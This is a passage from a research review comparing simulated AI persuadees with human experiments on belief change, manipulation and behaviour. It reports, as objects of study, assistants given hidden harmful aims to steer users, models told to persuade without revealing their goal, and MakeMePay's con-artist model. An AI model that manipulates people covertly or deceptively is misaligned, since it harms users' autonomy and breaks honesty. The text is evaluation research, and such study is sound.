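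The models did better at simulating whom people would follow. The average opinion of the peers the models chose correlated strongly with that of the peers people chose. But the models chose peers whose opinions were somewhat further from their own, whereas people preferred peers who held opinions close to theirs. A model can therefore choose peers similar to those a person chooses and still get the relationship between the person's beliefs and choices wrong.

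These errors could grow in simulations that run for many rounds, because the final opinion in one round becomes the starting opinion in the next. Pohl and colleagues call this "simulation drift". Even if a simulation begins with real opinions, the simulated ones may soon become unrealistic, and Pohl and colleagues' results suggest that models simulate opinion change badly when they start from unrealistic opinions. Drift is still a prediction, because the study tested only a single change of opinion on each topic.

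They also tested whether models could tell which arguments a person would find convincing. Each person ranked the three comments they had read, and the model simulating that person ranked the same three. The average correlation between the rankings was within 0.04 of zero for every model, no better than chance. People disagreed with one another about which comments were convincing, while each model gave similar rankings regardless of whom it was simulating. A single ranking could not have matched human rankings so varied well, and the models showed no sign of picking up the individual differences.

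### A simulator with explicit beliefs

In an ordinary synthetic participant, one language model reads the argument, chooses an answer and writes the reply, without a separate record of the participant's opinion. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* describes a simulator that separates these steps and stores beliefs in a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities in which a change to one affects the others. For the proposition that social media are making people stupid, one linked belief is that short videos reduce attention span. The researchers built networks for 27 debate propositions, with an average of 3.45 linked beliefs each.

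The simulator handles each of the persuader's messages in three steps:

1. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, splits the message into separate claims. For each claim it records which beliefs the claim concerns, how relevant it is to them, whether it helps the persuader, and how far it relies on logic, emotion or authority.
2. A program treats each claim as a small piece of evidence and raises or lowers the probabilities. The size of the change depends on the claim's relevance and on the kind of appeal to which this simulated person responds.
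3. The language model receives the new probabilities and the conversation so far and writes the simulated person's reply.

Suppose the persuader cites large studies showing that short videos harm concentration. The simulator might raise the probability of the belief about attention from 0.50 to 0.60, and the network might then raise the probability of the main proposition from 0.30 to 0.34. The same claim would have less effect on a simulated person who responds only to emotional appeals. The score comes from the network, so an overly agreeable reply in the third step can't directly inflate it.

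The researchers compared this simulator with two language-model persuadees. One received an ordinary prompt, and the other also received a description of the network but had no program to update it. To compare all three with people, the researchers asked 76 people about one proposition and its linked beliefs before and after a conversation. They then started the simulators from the same beliefs and compared the results with those of people whose starting beliefs were in the same band (low, middle or high).

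The "replay error" averages the absolute errors in the final belief about the proposition, the final linked beliefs, and how much the linked beliefs changed. It was 0.1429 for the network simulator, 0.1450 for the model with the network in its prompt, and 0.1454 for the ordinary model. Predicting people's results from those of other people who had started in the same bands gave an error of 0.1507.

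The network simulator's advantage over the ordinary model is only a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale. All the data concern one proposition, and the researchers ran each simulator several times from each person's starting beliefs, so its 252 runs provide much less information than 252 independent runs would. The researchers call the result "a pilot signal", and it does not establish which simulator is best.

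Nor does an error below the human figure mean that a simulator behaves like a person. People who start with similar beliefs can end up with very different ones, so one person is a poor predictor of another. The average of a group is, in expectation, at least as good a predictor as a randomly chosen member of it. If people's outcomes are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then

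expected error when one person predicts another = 2σ / √π ≈ 1.13σ

expected error when the group average predicts a person = σ × √(2 / π) ≈ 0.80σ

If 0.1507 came from comparing pairs of individuals under these conditions, predicting the average for every person would give an error of about 0.107. This would be lower than the error of all three simulators, although real people do not all respond identically.

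Human responses in the same project varied widely. When the researchers grouped people by how their beliefs changed over a conversation with GPT-5, one group of 44 people ended an average of about 4 points closer to the persuader's position, and another group of 40 ended about 44 points closer. People in the second group typically moved a long way early on and then partly back. A simulator that predicted the overall average would describe neither group well.

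GPT-5.4 also rated how human each conversation and its belief changes looked. The network simulator scored 81.3 out of 100 and real people scored 80.0, while both language-model persuadees scored about 64. These ratings separate the network simulator from the language-model persuadees much more clearly than the replay error does. But the judge is another automated proxy, and a score close to that of real people doesn't show that the simulator predicts what a person will believe.

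The simulators differed most in a test where the persuader gave no arguments and only repeated that the proposition was true or false. Both language-model persuadees moved further in response to repetition than to GPT-5's arguments, by 7.6 points for the ordinary model and 9.8 points for the model with the network in its prompt. The network simulator moved 6.9 points less in response to repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. On whether governments should be allowed to censor the internet, the ordinary model barely changed its answer in response to GPT-5 but went from 3 to 92 in response to repetition.

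The researchers assume that bare repetition does not persuade people. That assumption is reasonable for a jump of 89 points, but repetition does have some effect. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023), an early comparison of people and a language model, reconfirmed that people rate a statement as more truthful if they have seen it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. Simulated people should therefore probably move slightly rather than not at all, and finding out how much would require testing the repetitive persuader on real people.

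The choice of simulator also changed which persuader ranked highest. The repetitive persuader was compared with five current language models from different companies. It ranked second of the six against the ordinary model, first against the model with the network in its prompt, and last against the network simulator. In the nine-method comparison by Dementaviciute and colleagues, replacing one ordinary language-model persuadee with another left the rankings fairly similar. Together, these results suggest that changing how the persuadee works can matter far more than changing which model plays it.

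### From a rational bot to human persuadees

Giving a simulated persuadee an explicit rule for changing its beliefs does not by itself make it behave like a person. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* with a persuadee whose rule was completely known. They wanted to test whether people and o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, acting as persuaders, could work out what someone knew and wanted and then plan what to tell them.

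In the game, the persuader tries to get the persuadee to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal has three effects, such as making AI development faster or slower, which gives nine facts in all. The persuadee doesn't know four of them. It initially prefers a different proposal from the persuader's choice, and will switch to that choice if it learns two particular facts. But if it learns everything, it will choose the third proposal, so the persuader has to reveal those two facts and withhold others.

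In the first experiment, the persuadee was a bot that always chose the proposal that best fitted its assigned preferences and what it knew. GPT-4o classified the persuader's messages, but a fixed rule made the choice. The bot answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and ignored rhetoric. A persuader who reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

P = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2 × (6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

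The first factor is the chance of avoiding both facts that would spoil the plan. The bracket is the chance of having revealed both necessary facts, given that the first two were avoided. The probability peaks at about 7.5%, when six facts are revealed, so talking more is no substitute for finding out the bot's preferences.

The researchers showed persuaders what the persuadee knew and wanted in some games and hid it in others. They then repeated the game with human persuadees. In the second experiment, people took the bot's role, with assigned preferences and a small payment for choosing well. In the third, they used their own preferences, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. The table shows how often the persuader succeeded.

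| Persuadee | o3, information hidden | Human persuaders, information hidden | o3, information shown | Human persuaders, information shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned preferences | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own preferences | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

Results with the bot carried over only partly to human persuadees. When persuaders could see the information, o3 beat the human persuaders against all three kinds of persuadee, so the bot and human persuadees produced the same ranking. When the information was hidden, human persuaders did far better than o3 against the bot, but this advantage disappeared against human persuadees. o3 led by 51% to 34% in the second experiment, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the results don't show that the ranking reversed. Still, anyone who had tested o3 only on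 the bot with hidden information would have concluded that it could hardly persuade anyone.

Moore and colleagues also calculated what the bot would have chosen after the same disclosures as in the second experiment's conversations. With hidden information, o3's success would have fallen from 51% to 2% and the human persuaders' from 34% to 2%, so the bot would have been much harder to persuade even with the same facts. Models that predict belief change from recordings of real conversations also tend to understate it, though for different reasons.

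People's choices matched the bot's in 61% of games. In another 20% they chose something different that was equally good for them given what they knew, and in 19% they did better than the bot would have, so the differences were not simply mistakes. Part of the gap arose because the bot kept its first choice when two proposals looked equally good, whereas a person might go along with the persuader. People also volunteered information. In the second experiment, o3 asked about the persuadee's knowledge or wishes only 0.4 times per game when these were hidden, yet it won half the time.

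The bot isolated a particular skill, as intended, but the researchers did not design it to forecast human responses. The human samples also have weaknesses. In the second experiment, the researchers discarded 182 of 413 games because the persuadee's first choice did not fit the assigned preferences. The remaining persuadees had initially chosen as the bot would, but even they responded differently from the bot once the conversation began. The 94% success rate in the third experiment comes from only 18 games.

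### More favourable comparisons

Some researchers who use simulated persuadees report that their results agree with those from people. In *Persuade Me if You Can*, Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025) had one model try to persuade another over several turns, on both subjective claims and misinformation. They checked the system with human evaluations and report that its results align with human assessments from earlier studies. In their tests, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o were about equally persuasive, and both outperformed Claude 3 Haiku by 30%.

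This is evidence that simulated conversations can capture broad differences between models. It supports agreement with humans on how models rank more than on the size of their effects, because human assessments from other studies can't show how far a person would have moved in these conversations. GPT-4o was over 50% more resistant to misinformation than Llama-3.3-70B when it played the persuadee, so the size of a simulated effect depends heavily on which model plays that role.

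The second part of the 2023 comparison that tested the illusory truth effect simulated an existing experiment on populist framing, in which news stories set ordinary people against elites or immigrants. The language model reproduced several of the human results, including one that had surprised the original researchers, who found that framing the news against immigrants made it less persuasive. However, the model's training data might have included the experiment's findings, a problem that Pohl and colleagues also raise about their Reddit comments.

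In the human experiment, the effect of populist framing depended on how much worse off than others participants felt. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* found no such relationship in the simulated data, although the model had reproduced several of the average effects.

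## Models that predict belief change from real conversations

Researchers can also give a model the text of real conversations and test how well it predicts which people changed their minds. Because the arguments and replies are real, wrong predictions must come from the model's judgement of the person or from noise in the record of what that person believed, not from a badly simulated conversation.

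### Advice with a hidden aim

Shen and colleagues built such a test, called PUPPET, from 1,035 advice conversations they collected in the US and UK. Each person filled in a questionnaire about their background, values and personality, then talked to GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. Before and after the conversation, they rated a statement related to their question from 0 to 100. People who asked whether to trust companies with their data, for example, rated the statement that companies generally act in users' best interests.

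Each person used one of six versions of the assistant, assigned at random. Two had no hidden aim. The other four had either a harmful aim, such as getting people to share more data than necessary, or a prosocial one, such as pointing them to cheaper products. Some versions also drew on the person's questionnaire answers. The odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high for people whose assistant had a harmful aim as for everyone else.

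Ratings moved by 15.7 points on average, ignoring direction, but the average shift towards the statement was only 3.3 points. Many movements cancelled out, probably in part because harmful and prosocial aims pushed people in opposite directions.

The table shows how well four models predicted these shifts from the transcripts and first ratings. The last column compares each model's squared errors with those from guessing the average shift for everyone. It is calculated from the reported errors and the standard deviation of the actual shifts, which was 22.4 points.

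| Model | Correlation with actual shift | Average predicted shift (actual: 3.3) | Average prediction with personal details | Mean absolute error | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 14.3 | 20% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.41 | 5.5 | 4.8 | 15.9 | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.44 | 6.1 | 5.2 | 16.6 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 15.6 | 10% |

Shen and colleagues summarise this as models systematically underestimating how far people's beliefs move. But when the models had just the transcript, only GPT-4o clearly underestimated the average change, by 1.3 points, which is only about twice the standard error. Gemini and Llama overestimated it by 2.2 and 2.8 points, and DeepSeek was almost exactly right.

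The researchers also gave the models the questionnaire answers. This hardly helped the models predict whose beliefs would shift. Three of the correlations changed by less than 0.01, and DeepSeek's rose from 0.38 to 0.42. But all four models predicted a smaller average shift, which brought Gemini and Llama closer to the human average and took GPT-4o and DeepSeek further from it.

Accuracy varied with the assistant's aim. GPT-4o's correlation reached 0.54 when a personalised assistant had a harmful aim. All four models did worst when a personalised assistant had a prosocial aim, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.34. The researchers suggest that belief change is easier to predict when the persuasion is more overt. However, each condition had only about 170 people, if the conditions were of equal size. For three of the four models, typical error size also did not differ significantly between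 conditions.

### How much a correlation of 0.4 explains

The square of a correlation is the share of the variance that a straight-line prediction can account for. A correlation of 0.4 therefore explains 16% of the variance in belief shift and leaves 84% unexplained. In this dataset, the typical error of the best such prediction would be

22.4 × √(1 − 0.16) ≈ 20.5 points

compared with 22.4 points for guessing the average every time. If predictions and shifts were both normally distributed, a model with this correlation could tell which of two people had moved further up the scale 63% of the time. A coin would get 50%.

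Even this modest improvement requires predictions of the right size. Llama's correlation of 0.44 would allow a 19% reduction in squared error, but its predictions achieved only 4%. Its mean absolute error was 16.6 points, worse than the 15.7 points from predicting that nobody would change. GPT-4o's error was 1.4 points lower than that no-change baseline. A developer with a human sample could rescale Llama's predictions and recover most of the lost reduction in error, but rescaling would not raise the correlation.

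A well-calibrated model with weak information has to understate large individual changes. If its predictions correlate with the actual shifts at 0.46, it minimises squared error when the standard deviation of its predictions is 0.46 times that of the actual shifts, or about 10 points. People who moved 50 points would then get an average prediction of about 13. This does not show that the model underestimates people's willingness to change their minds in general, because its information is too weak to identify in advance who will change unusually much.

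Some of the correlation may not come from the conversation. Limited room on the scale and random error in the first rating both make high ratings tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, whatever the assistant says. If the first and final ratings have the same spread, then

correlation between first rating and shift = −(standard deviation of shifts) / (2 × standard deviation of ratings)

Ratings spread evenly from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of about 29, which gives a correlation of about −0.39 between the first rating and the shift. If a rule ignored the transcript and moved everybody part of the way towards the middle, its predictions would correlate with the actual shifts at about 0.39, almost as well as the models' predictions did. Shen and colleagues interpret their correlations as evidence that the content of a conversation carries information about belief change. Giving the same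 models the first rating without the transcript would show how much the transcript adds.

A company might want to use such a predictor to estimate from its chat logs how strongly its assistant influences users. But users don't rate their beliefs before asking for advice, so a predictor that depends heavily on the first rating would lose much of its accuracy.

### Manipulative tactics and belief change

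Most earlier manipulation benchmarks had no data on what people came to believe. Shen and colleagues name Anthropic's 2024 persuasion study as one of the few exceptions. To test whether existing detectors track belief change, they had GPT-4o apply the prompts from four earlier frameworks to all 1,035 conversations. For some prompts, GPT-4o had to judge whether the text contained manipulation, and for others it had to rate the assistant's truthfulness or fairness.

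Only one measure, a rating of overall persuasiveness from 1 to 5, correlated significantly with the size of the belief shift. Its correlation of 0.137 accounts for less than 2% of the variation in ranks. The correlation was 0.039 for a detector developed on courtroom dialogue and −0.022 for one developed on film dialogue.

The detectors may still identify tactics well. In a small validation sample, an LLM judge's ratings correlated at 0.57 with those of trained annotators. But labelling tactics is uncertain, and two annotators gave the same label to only 55% of the assistant's turns. Even a perfect list of tactics would describe only what the assistant did. It would not show whether the user's mind changed, since a suspicious user may be unmoved by flattery and another may be persuaded by friendly advice with no obvious tactic.

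The choice of outcome also made a low correlation more likely. The researchers compared the detectors with the size of the shift regardless of its direction, so someone who moved 20 points away from the assistant's advice counted the same as someone who moved 20 points towards it. Movement towards the assistant's hidden aim would be a fairer outcome for a manipulation detector. The results are therefore stronger evidence that detected tactics do not predict how much a rating moves than that they do not predict successful manipulation. They do support keeping propensity and efficacy separate, as the Google DeepMind researchers did in their human experiments.

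### Replies that changed a poster's view

PUPPET relies on ratings that researchers asked people to give. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. A poster who changes their mind answers the successful reply with the Greek letter delta. Chen and colleagues took 3,016 replies that had earned a delta and paired each with a reply to the same post that had not. They used only direct replies to the post and left out cases where the delta came after further discussion, so that each success reflected a single argument.

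Eight models judged every reply separately. Since half the replies had succeeded, guessing would be right 50% of the time, and Cohen's κ is twice the share of correct answers, minus 1. GPT-5.5 had the highest κ, 0.178, which means it was right 59% of the time. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest and was right 54% of the time. The models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with the posters.

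To find out why, the researchers estimated how nine features of the post and reply were associated with successful persuasion, for the posters and for the models. The table gives odds ratios for seven of them. A value above 1 means the feature went with more persuasion after accounting for the others, and a value below 1 means it went with less.

| Feature | Posters | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
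| Reply contains a link | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Reply uses different vocabulary from the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Reply uses more definitive words, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reply uses more words such as "we" and "our" | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |
| Longer original post | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Post uses more words such as "I" and "my" | 0.99 (not significant) | 1.16 |

Reply length and links were associated with persuasion in the same direction for posters and models. The two differed most clearly on new material. Posters were more often persuaded by replies whose vocabulary differed from their own, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the post. Different vocabulary is only a rough sign of a new idea, and none of these associations shows what caused a poster to change their mind. For example, a long reply with links may also be better researched.

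The researchers also had GPT-5.1 label each reply for appeals to logic, emotion and credibility. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded 42% of posters but only 24% of the models on average, though that gap is based on about 60 replies, 1% of the sample. Replies that combined all three appeals were more common, at 15% of the sample, and persuaded 57% of posters and 66% of the models. Other combinations that included credibility also persuaded the models more often than the posters. Whether the post concerned a fact, a value or a policy made no measurable difference to agreement.

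ChangeMyView posters are unusual in that they have volunteered to hear counterarguments. Chen and colleagues also describe the forum's users as probably young, English-speaking and politically engaged. The models had no information about a poster beyond the post.

A missing delta is harder to interpret than a delta. The poster may have been unconvinced, but may also have been partly persuaded, conceded later in the thread below the reply, or never read it. If a share m of the unmarked replies had changed the poster's view, even a judge that always knew the truth would reach a κ of only 1 − m with the deltas. But m would have to be 0.82 to bring that judge down to GPT-5.5's κ, so wrongly labelled replies alone are very unlikely to explain the poor agreement.

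### Playing the poster or observing them

The wording of the prompt can affect whether a model overstates or understates persuasion. In the results above, the models played the poster and judged whether the reply had changed "their" view. Chen and colleagues also asked the model to predict, as an outside observer, how the poster would react to the same reply.

When Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite played the poster, it accepted about 80% of the replies, although only half had persuaded the real poster. As an observer, it predicted success for about 20%. It was wrong almost equally often in both roles (46% and 47% of the time), but as the poster it mostly accepted replies that had failed, while as an observer it mostly missed replies that had succeeded. All eight models predicted less persuasion as observers than as the poster, and as observers they all missed more successes than they wrongly predicted.

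The researchers attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever is addressing it. A model playing the poster treats the reply as addressed to itself, so it is more likely to agree. People, by contrast, usually expect a persuasive message to affect others more than themselves. Giving the models the observer's role also brought most of their odds ratios closer to the posters', but not those for reply length or the poster's use of "I" and "my".

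Most simulated persuadees also answer in the first person, so this could help explain why many of them overstate change. It can't be a general rule, because GLM-4.7 accepted only about a third of the replies even when playing the poster. The PUPPET prompts also told the models to act as observers, specifically research analysts, and two of the four models still overestimated the average shift.

### Recognising a change of mind and predicting one

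A judge model looks much more accurate when it can read the person's reaction. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models persuade simulated people with detailed personalities. The researchers checked their judge, DeepSeek-v3.2, on real ChangeMyView discussions, where it scored from 1 to 9 how far the persuader changed the poster's attitude. Its AUC was 96%, meaning that a randomly chosen successful discussion had a 96% probability of receiving a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, compared with 50% by chance.

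This task differs from Chen and colleagues' because the judge was instructed to base its score on the poster's own responses. Persuaded posters say so in a reply, so the judge mainly had to recognise a concession already in the text. That is useful for labelling finished conversations, but it doesn't show that the judge could have predicted the outcome.

Han and colleagues then removed the poster's last message and had a simulated poster write a replacement. When the judge scored these altered discussions, its AUC for predicting the real outcomes fell to 66.9%, or 60.5% if the simulated poster had no personality profile. If the scores for successful and unsuccessful discussions were normally distributed with equal variance, an AUC of 66.9% would correspond to about 62% accuracy on a sample split evenly between the two. This is close to GPT-5.5's 59%, even though the simulated poster could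 read the real poster's earlier messages.

The judge's rating of how well the persuader had argued predicted belief change better than the simulated poster did, with an AUC of 76.6%. The judge was told not to base this rating mainly on whether the poster changed their mind, but it could still see the poster's real reaction, which may have influenced the rating.

In one study, five people held 50 debates with a model, and simulated versions of those people debated the same model on the same topics. The judge's average persuasion score was 4.94 with the people and 4.77 with the simulations, but the scores for matching conversations correlated at only 0.45. Five participants are too few for a precise estimate, and the scores came from the judge rather than from the participants' own reports of whether they had changed their minds.

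### Comparing arguments and predicting people

A model can predict fairly well which of two arguments most people will find more persuasive, even though individuals often disagree. Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026), in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, asked 288 people to compare machine-written arguments for banning single-use plastics. Each person judged 10 pairs from a pool of 50. Two people who saw the same pair agreed only 56% of the time, while GPT-5-mini chose the majority's favourite 72% of the time.

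These percentages don't mean that the model was far better than people at judging arguments. A majority is easier to match than another individual, because combining many votes removes much of the variation in personal taste. If a share p of people chose the more popular argument in every pair, two people would agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.56

which gives p ≈ 0.67. A typical person would therefore match the majority about 67% of the time. The model's 72% comes from 50 pairs and has a standard error of about 6 points, so it did roughly as well as a typical participant. Bamberger and colleagues made a more direct comparison by leaving out one participant at a time. The model matched the remaining participants at least as well as the person left out did in 84% of cases. All this concerns a single topic and a single judge, and nobody measured whether the arguments changed anyone's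 mind.

Predicting an individual's belief shift is harder because the shift also depends on the person, and there are no other judgements to average. Each pair in the plastics study had about 58 judgements, while each PUPPET shift comes from two ratings by one person.

A calculation shows how large this difference can be. Suppose that the average effects of different arguments have a variance of 4, and that people's responses to the same argument have a variance of 484, as in the earlier reliability example. A judge that knew the average effect of every argument would rank the arguments perfectly. Its correlation with the shifts of individual people would still be only

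√(4 / (4 + 484)) ≈ 0.09

A judge can therefore be equally skilled at both tasks and still agree almost perfectly with people about arguments but hardly at all about individuals. A model needs information about the particular person, such as their replies or their first rating, to reach the correlations of about 0.4 in PUPPET.

A judge model that accurately predicts how people rate a conversation may still fail to predict average belief change. In the 4,088 conversations of *DeliberationBench*, participants found DeepSeek-V3 compelling and rated GPT-5 significantly lower than other models on most qualities. Yet the six models did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's beliefs. The study could have missed small differences, but a judge trained to reproduce the participants' ratings would have distinguished the models far more clearly than the measured belief change did.

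## Simulated actions against real actions

A persuader can change what people say they believe without changing what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two large UK experiments, from September 2025 and March 2026, that measured both. Participants rated their support for one of eight real petitions, such as one asking for parliamentary seats to match how people vote. They then talked for about seven minutes with an AI model instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim, and rated their support again. A control group talked to a model about a neutral topic, such as recycling.

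People who said they were willing to sign the petition could go to a separate website, where they had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind it. The researchers counted only those who completed every step. The table shows how much the persuasive conversations increased signing and other actions, compared with the control group.

| Action | September 2025 (8,000 participants) | March 2026 (9,950 participants) |
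|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Directed a charity payment to the petition's organisation instead of another charity | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Gave part of their own bonus to the organisation | +4.9% of the bonus | Not measured |
| Clicked up to 100 times to raise money for it | +2.3 clicks | Not measured |

The effects look smallest where people gave up their own money or did tedious work, though this comparison is rough because the units differ. Without one petition, about child poverty, the clicking result was not statistically significant.

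Support for the petition also rose, by 0.15 standard deviations in the March experiment. But the conversations that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. The September experiment combined five models with three kinds of prompt, and across these 15 conditions the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was only 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies compared in the March experiment, it was 0.18.

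So few conditions leave a lot of room for error. The 95% intervals run from about −0.47 to 0.55 for the September correlation and from −0.60 to 0.79 for the March one, so a moderate relationship is still possible. Noise in the signing results is a less likely explanation for the low correlation in March. The test of whether the eight strategies differed in their effect on signing gave a χ² of 22.42, and noise alone would give 7 on average. That allows a rough estimate of how reliably the experiment measured the differences between strategies:

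reliability ≈ 1 − 7 / 22.42 ≈ 0.69

With perfectly measured attitudes, the correlation could have reached √0.69, or about 0.83.

The results for factual information strengthen the evidence that effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour are separate. In September, telling models to use information about the issue raised petition support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for prompts drawn at random from a pool of 200. The effects on signing were almost the same, at 12 and 13 percentage points. In March, the information strategy was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at producing signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies. People's ratings of how much they had learned correlated strongly with the effects on attitudes (0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments) but not with the effects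 on signing (−0.15 and −0.16).

The conversations mainly changed the attitudes of people who did not already support the petition, but they mainly increased signing among people who did. A supporter can give the same high rating before and after a conversation and still sign because of it.

### What a perfect belief proxy would miss

A simulation that exactly reproduced the effect of all eight strategies on petition support would still have a correlation of 0.18 with signing, because that is how well the human attitudes predicted signing. A campaign that used the simulation to choose a strategy might pick factual information, which produced the fewest signatures. A safety tester looking for the strategy that most affects behaviour could make the same mistake. For people who already supported the petition, the simulation could correctly show little change in attitude but miss most of the new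 signatures.

The simulation would still correctly predict that these conversations had some effect, since attitudes and signing both rose on average. The correlations compare strategies rather than individuals, so they don't show that a person's beliefs are unrelated to their actions. Supporters of a petition may well be more likely to sign it than opponents.

Larger differences between persuaders may carry over from attitudes to actions more reliably than smaller ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI changed attitudes by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did, and it also raised more money. But they gave the AI different instructions in the two experiments. It gave people information about the issue in the attitude experiment and explained what a donation would achieve in the fundraising one. The researchers chose the second approach because it had worked on behaviour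 before. The AI's lead in donations might have been smaller if it had used its attitude strategy.

### Intentions, simulated acts and real acts

Researchers use "behaviour" for outcomes that require very different things of a person. A stated intention is what someone says they expect to do, such as "I would give £5". In a costless simulated act, the person or model makes the choice within a scenario, but no money changes hands. A real act in a study has a consequence, or the participant believes it does, as in Google DeepMind's experiments with an invented non-profit. Lasting behaviour is what the person does weeks or months later, when nobody is paying them to take part.

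Synthetic participants usually only state intentions or take actions that require them to give up nothing, so a "donation" in their results is not equivalent to a gift of real money, even to the same charity.

### MakeMePay with models and with people

The nine methods that Dementaviciute and colleagues compared include MakeMePay, OpenAI's con-artist test. According to Sherwood News' *How risky are OpenAI's new o1 models*, the con artist's target is a second model playing a "mark" who has just received $100 and can give away some or all of it. *Make Me Pay* is a version for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, that lets researchers test models from any company.

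Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, put people in the mark's position. They mainly wanted to test whether teaching people how language models work makes them harder to persuade. They recruited American adults online and used ChatGPT-4o as the persuader. In the MakeMePay scenario, participants exchanged six to ten rounds of messages with it and then decided whether to pay an amount between $0.01 and $100. The researchers told participants beforehand that they would not lose real money but should act as if they would.

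In the control group, 32.4% of people paid. Fan and colleagues compare this with a 57% success rate that they say OpenAI reported for ChatGPT-4o, and suggest that tests between models may overestimate how easily people are persuaded. However, the 57% seems to be the result for GPT-4.5. Schmalbach's *GPT-4.5*, a blog post about OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), gives 57% for that model and 1% for GPT-4o.

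If Schmalbach's figures are right, the comparison reverses when the persuader is the same. In those figures, GPT-4o got money from about 1% of the simulated targets and about a third of the human ones. The simulation would then have greatly understated how easily people are persuaded.

The designs differ too much for either comparison to support a numerical estimate of the error. Fan and colleagues wrote their own prompts and had the model tailor its messages to each participant's demographic details. GPT-4o's 1% may also partly reflect refusals to play the con artist. The human figure is also imprecise. If the control participants were split evenly among the study's three scenarios, about 44 were in this one, which gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

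What people did just before the conversation may also have affected the result. The control group had watched a video on the history of AI, and their average trust in AI then fell from 4.91 to 4.54 on a seven-point scale. The other participants had completed an interactive tutorial in which they played a language model in training. Across the three scenarios, their odds of being persuaded were 42% lower than the control group's. People who had done neither might have paid more often than either group.

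The human participants also paid with imaginary money. Control participants who agreed to pay gave an average of $60.82, about five hours' earnings at the $12 an hour they received for the study. Few would probably have sent that much of their own money to a stranger who gave no specific reason for needing it. But using imaginary money for both people and models makes them easier to compare. Neither has anything to lose, so if the prompts and persuader matched, any remaining difference would come from how they respond to the conversation.

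### Real and simulated gifts to Save the Children

Hackenburg and colleagues used real money in their donation experiment. After a conversation, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Some had talked to Claude Opus 4.6, some to a professional canvasser whose firm had raised money for the charity, and some to an AI about a neutral topic. None of the 2,888 participants knew whether their partner was a person or a model.

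Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21.3 pence (95% interval 16.6 to 26.0) compared with the neutral conversation, while the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, and those who gave donated an average of 12.9 pence more.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, had models try to persuade simulated people to donate part of an imaginary $2 payment to the same charity. They used 200 personas and ran each one three times per condition. The simulated people gave something in 85% to 97% of conversations, and the average gift was between $0.63 and $0.76.

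The researchers tested a new setup in which the persuader sends its messages through the interface that models use to operate software tools and keeps its earlier reasoning. This raised the average gift by 12.3% for Qwen3.8-Flash and 3.7% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, compared with ordinary conversation with reasoning switched on. The experiment had no human persuadees, so it can't show whether people would also give more.

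The table lists these results alongside MakeMePay's. Each row reports a different quantity or a different kind of persuadee, so the difference between two results does not measure a simulation's error.

| Experiment | Persuadee | Money available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MakeMePay with GPT-4.5 as the con artist, as reported by Schmalbach | Model | Imaginary $100 | 57% success rate |
| MakeMePay scenario, Fan and colleagues | American adults | Imaginary, up to $100 | 32.4% of the control group paid |
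| Save the Children, Fan and colleagues | American adults | Imaginary, up to $100 | Control participants who gave donated $62.54 on average |
| Save the Children, Chen, Lin and colleagues | Models with personas | Imaginary $2 | Average gift of $0.63 to $0.76 |
| Save the Children, Hackenburg and colleagues | British adults | Real £1 bonus | Average gift 21.3 pence above the control group |

The simulated gifts, at 32% to 38% of the $2, can't be compared directly with the 21.3% of the bonus in the UK experiment. The UK figure is a treatment effect, while the simulated figure is the whole gift, with no simulated control group to compare it with.

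The high donation rate also makes it hard to detect a better persuader. DeepSeek-v4-Flash obtained a gift in about 93% of conversations under each of the three methods that Chen, Lin and colleagues tried. The size of the gifts differed slightly between methods, but the donation rate did not reflect this.

A matched experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could use the UK prompts with simulated persuadees, give them the same £1 choice and include the neutral conversation. Replaying the original conversations to a model would be harder for outsiders, because UK AI Security Institute policy prevents the team from sharing most of the transcripts. The team explains that the transcripts often contain personal data and that others could use transcripts linked to outcomes to train more persuasive models.

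### Purchase intentions and prices

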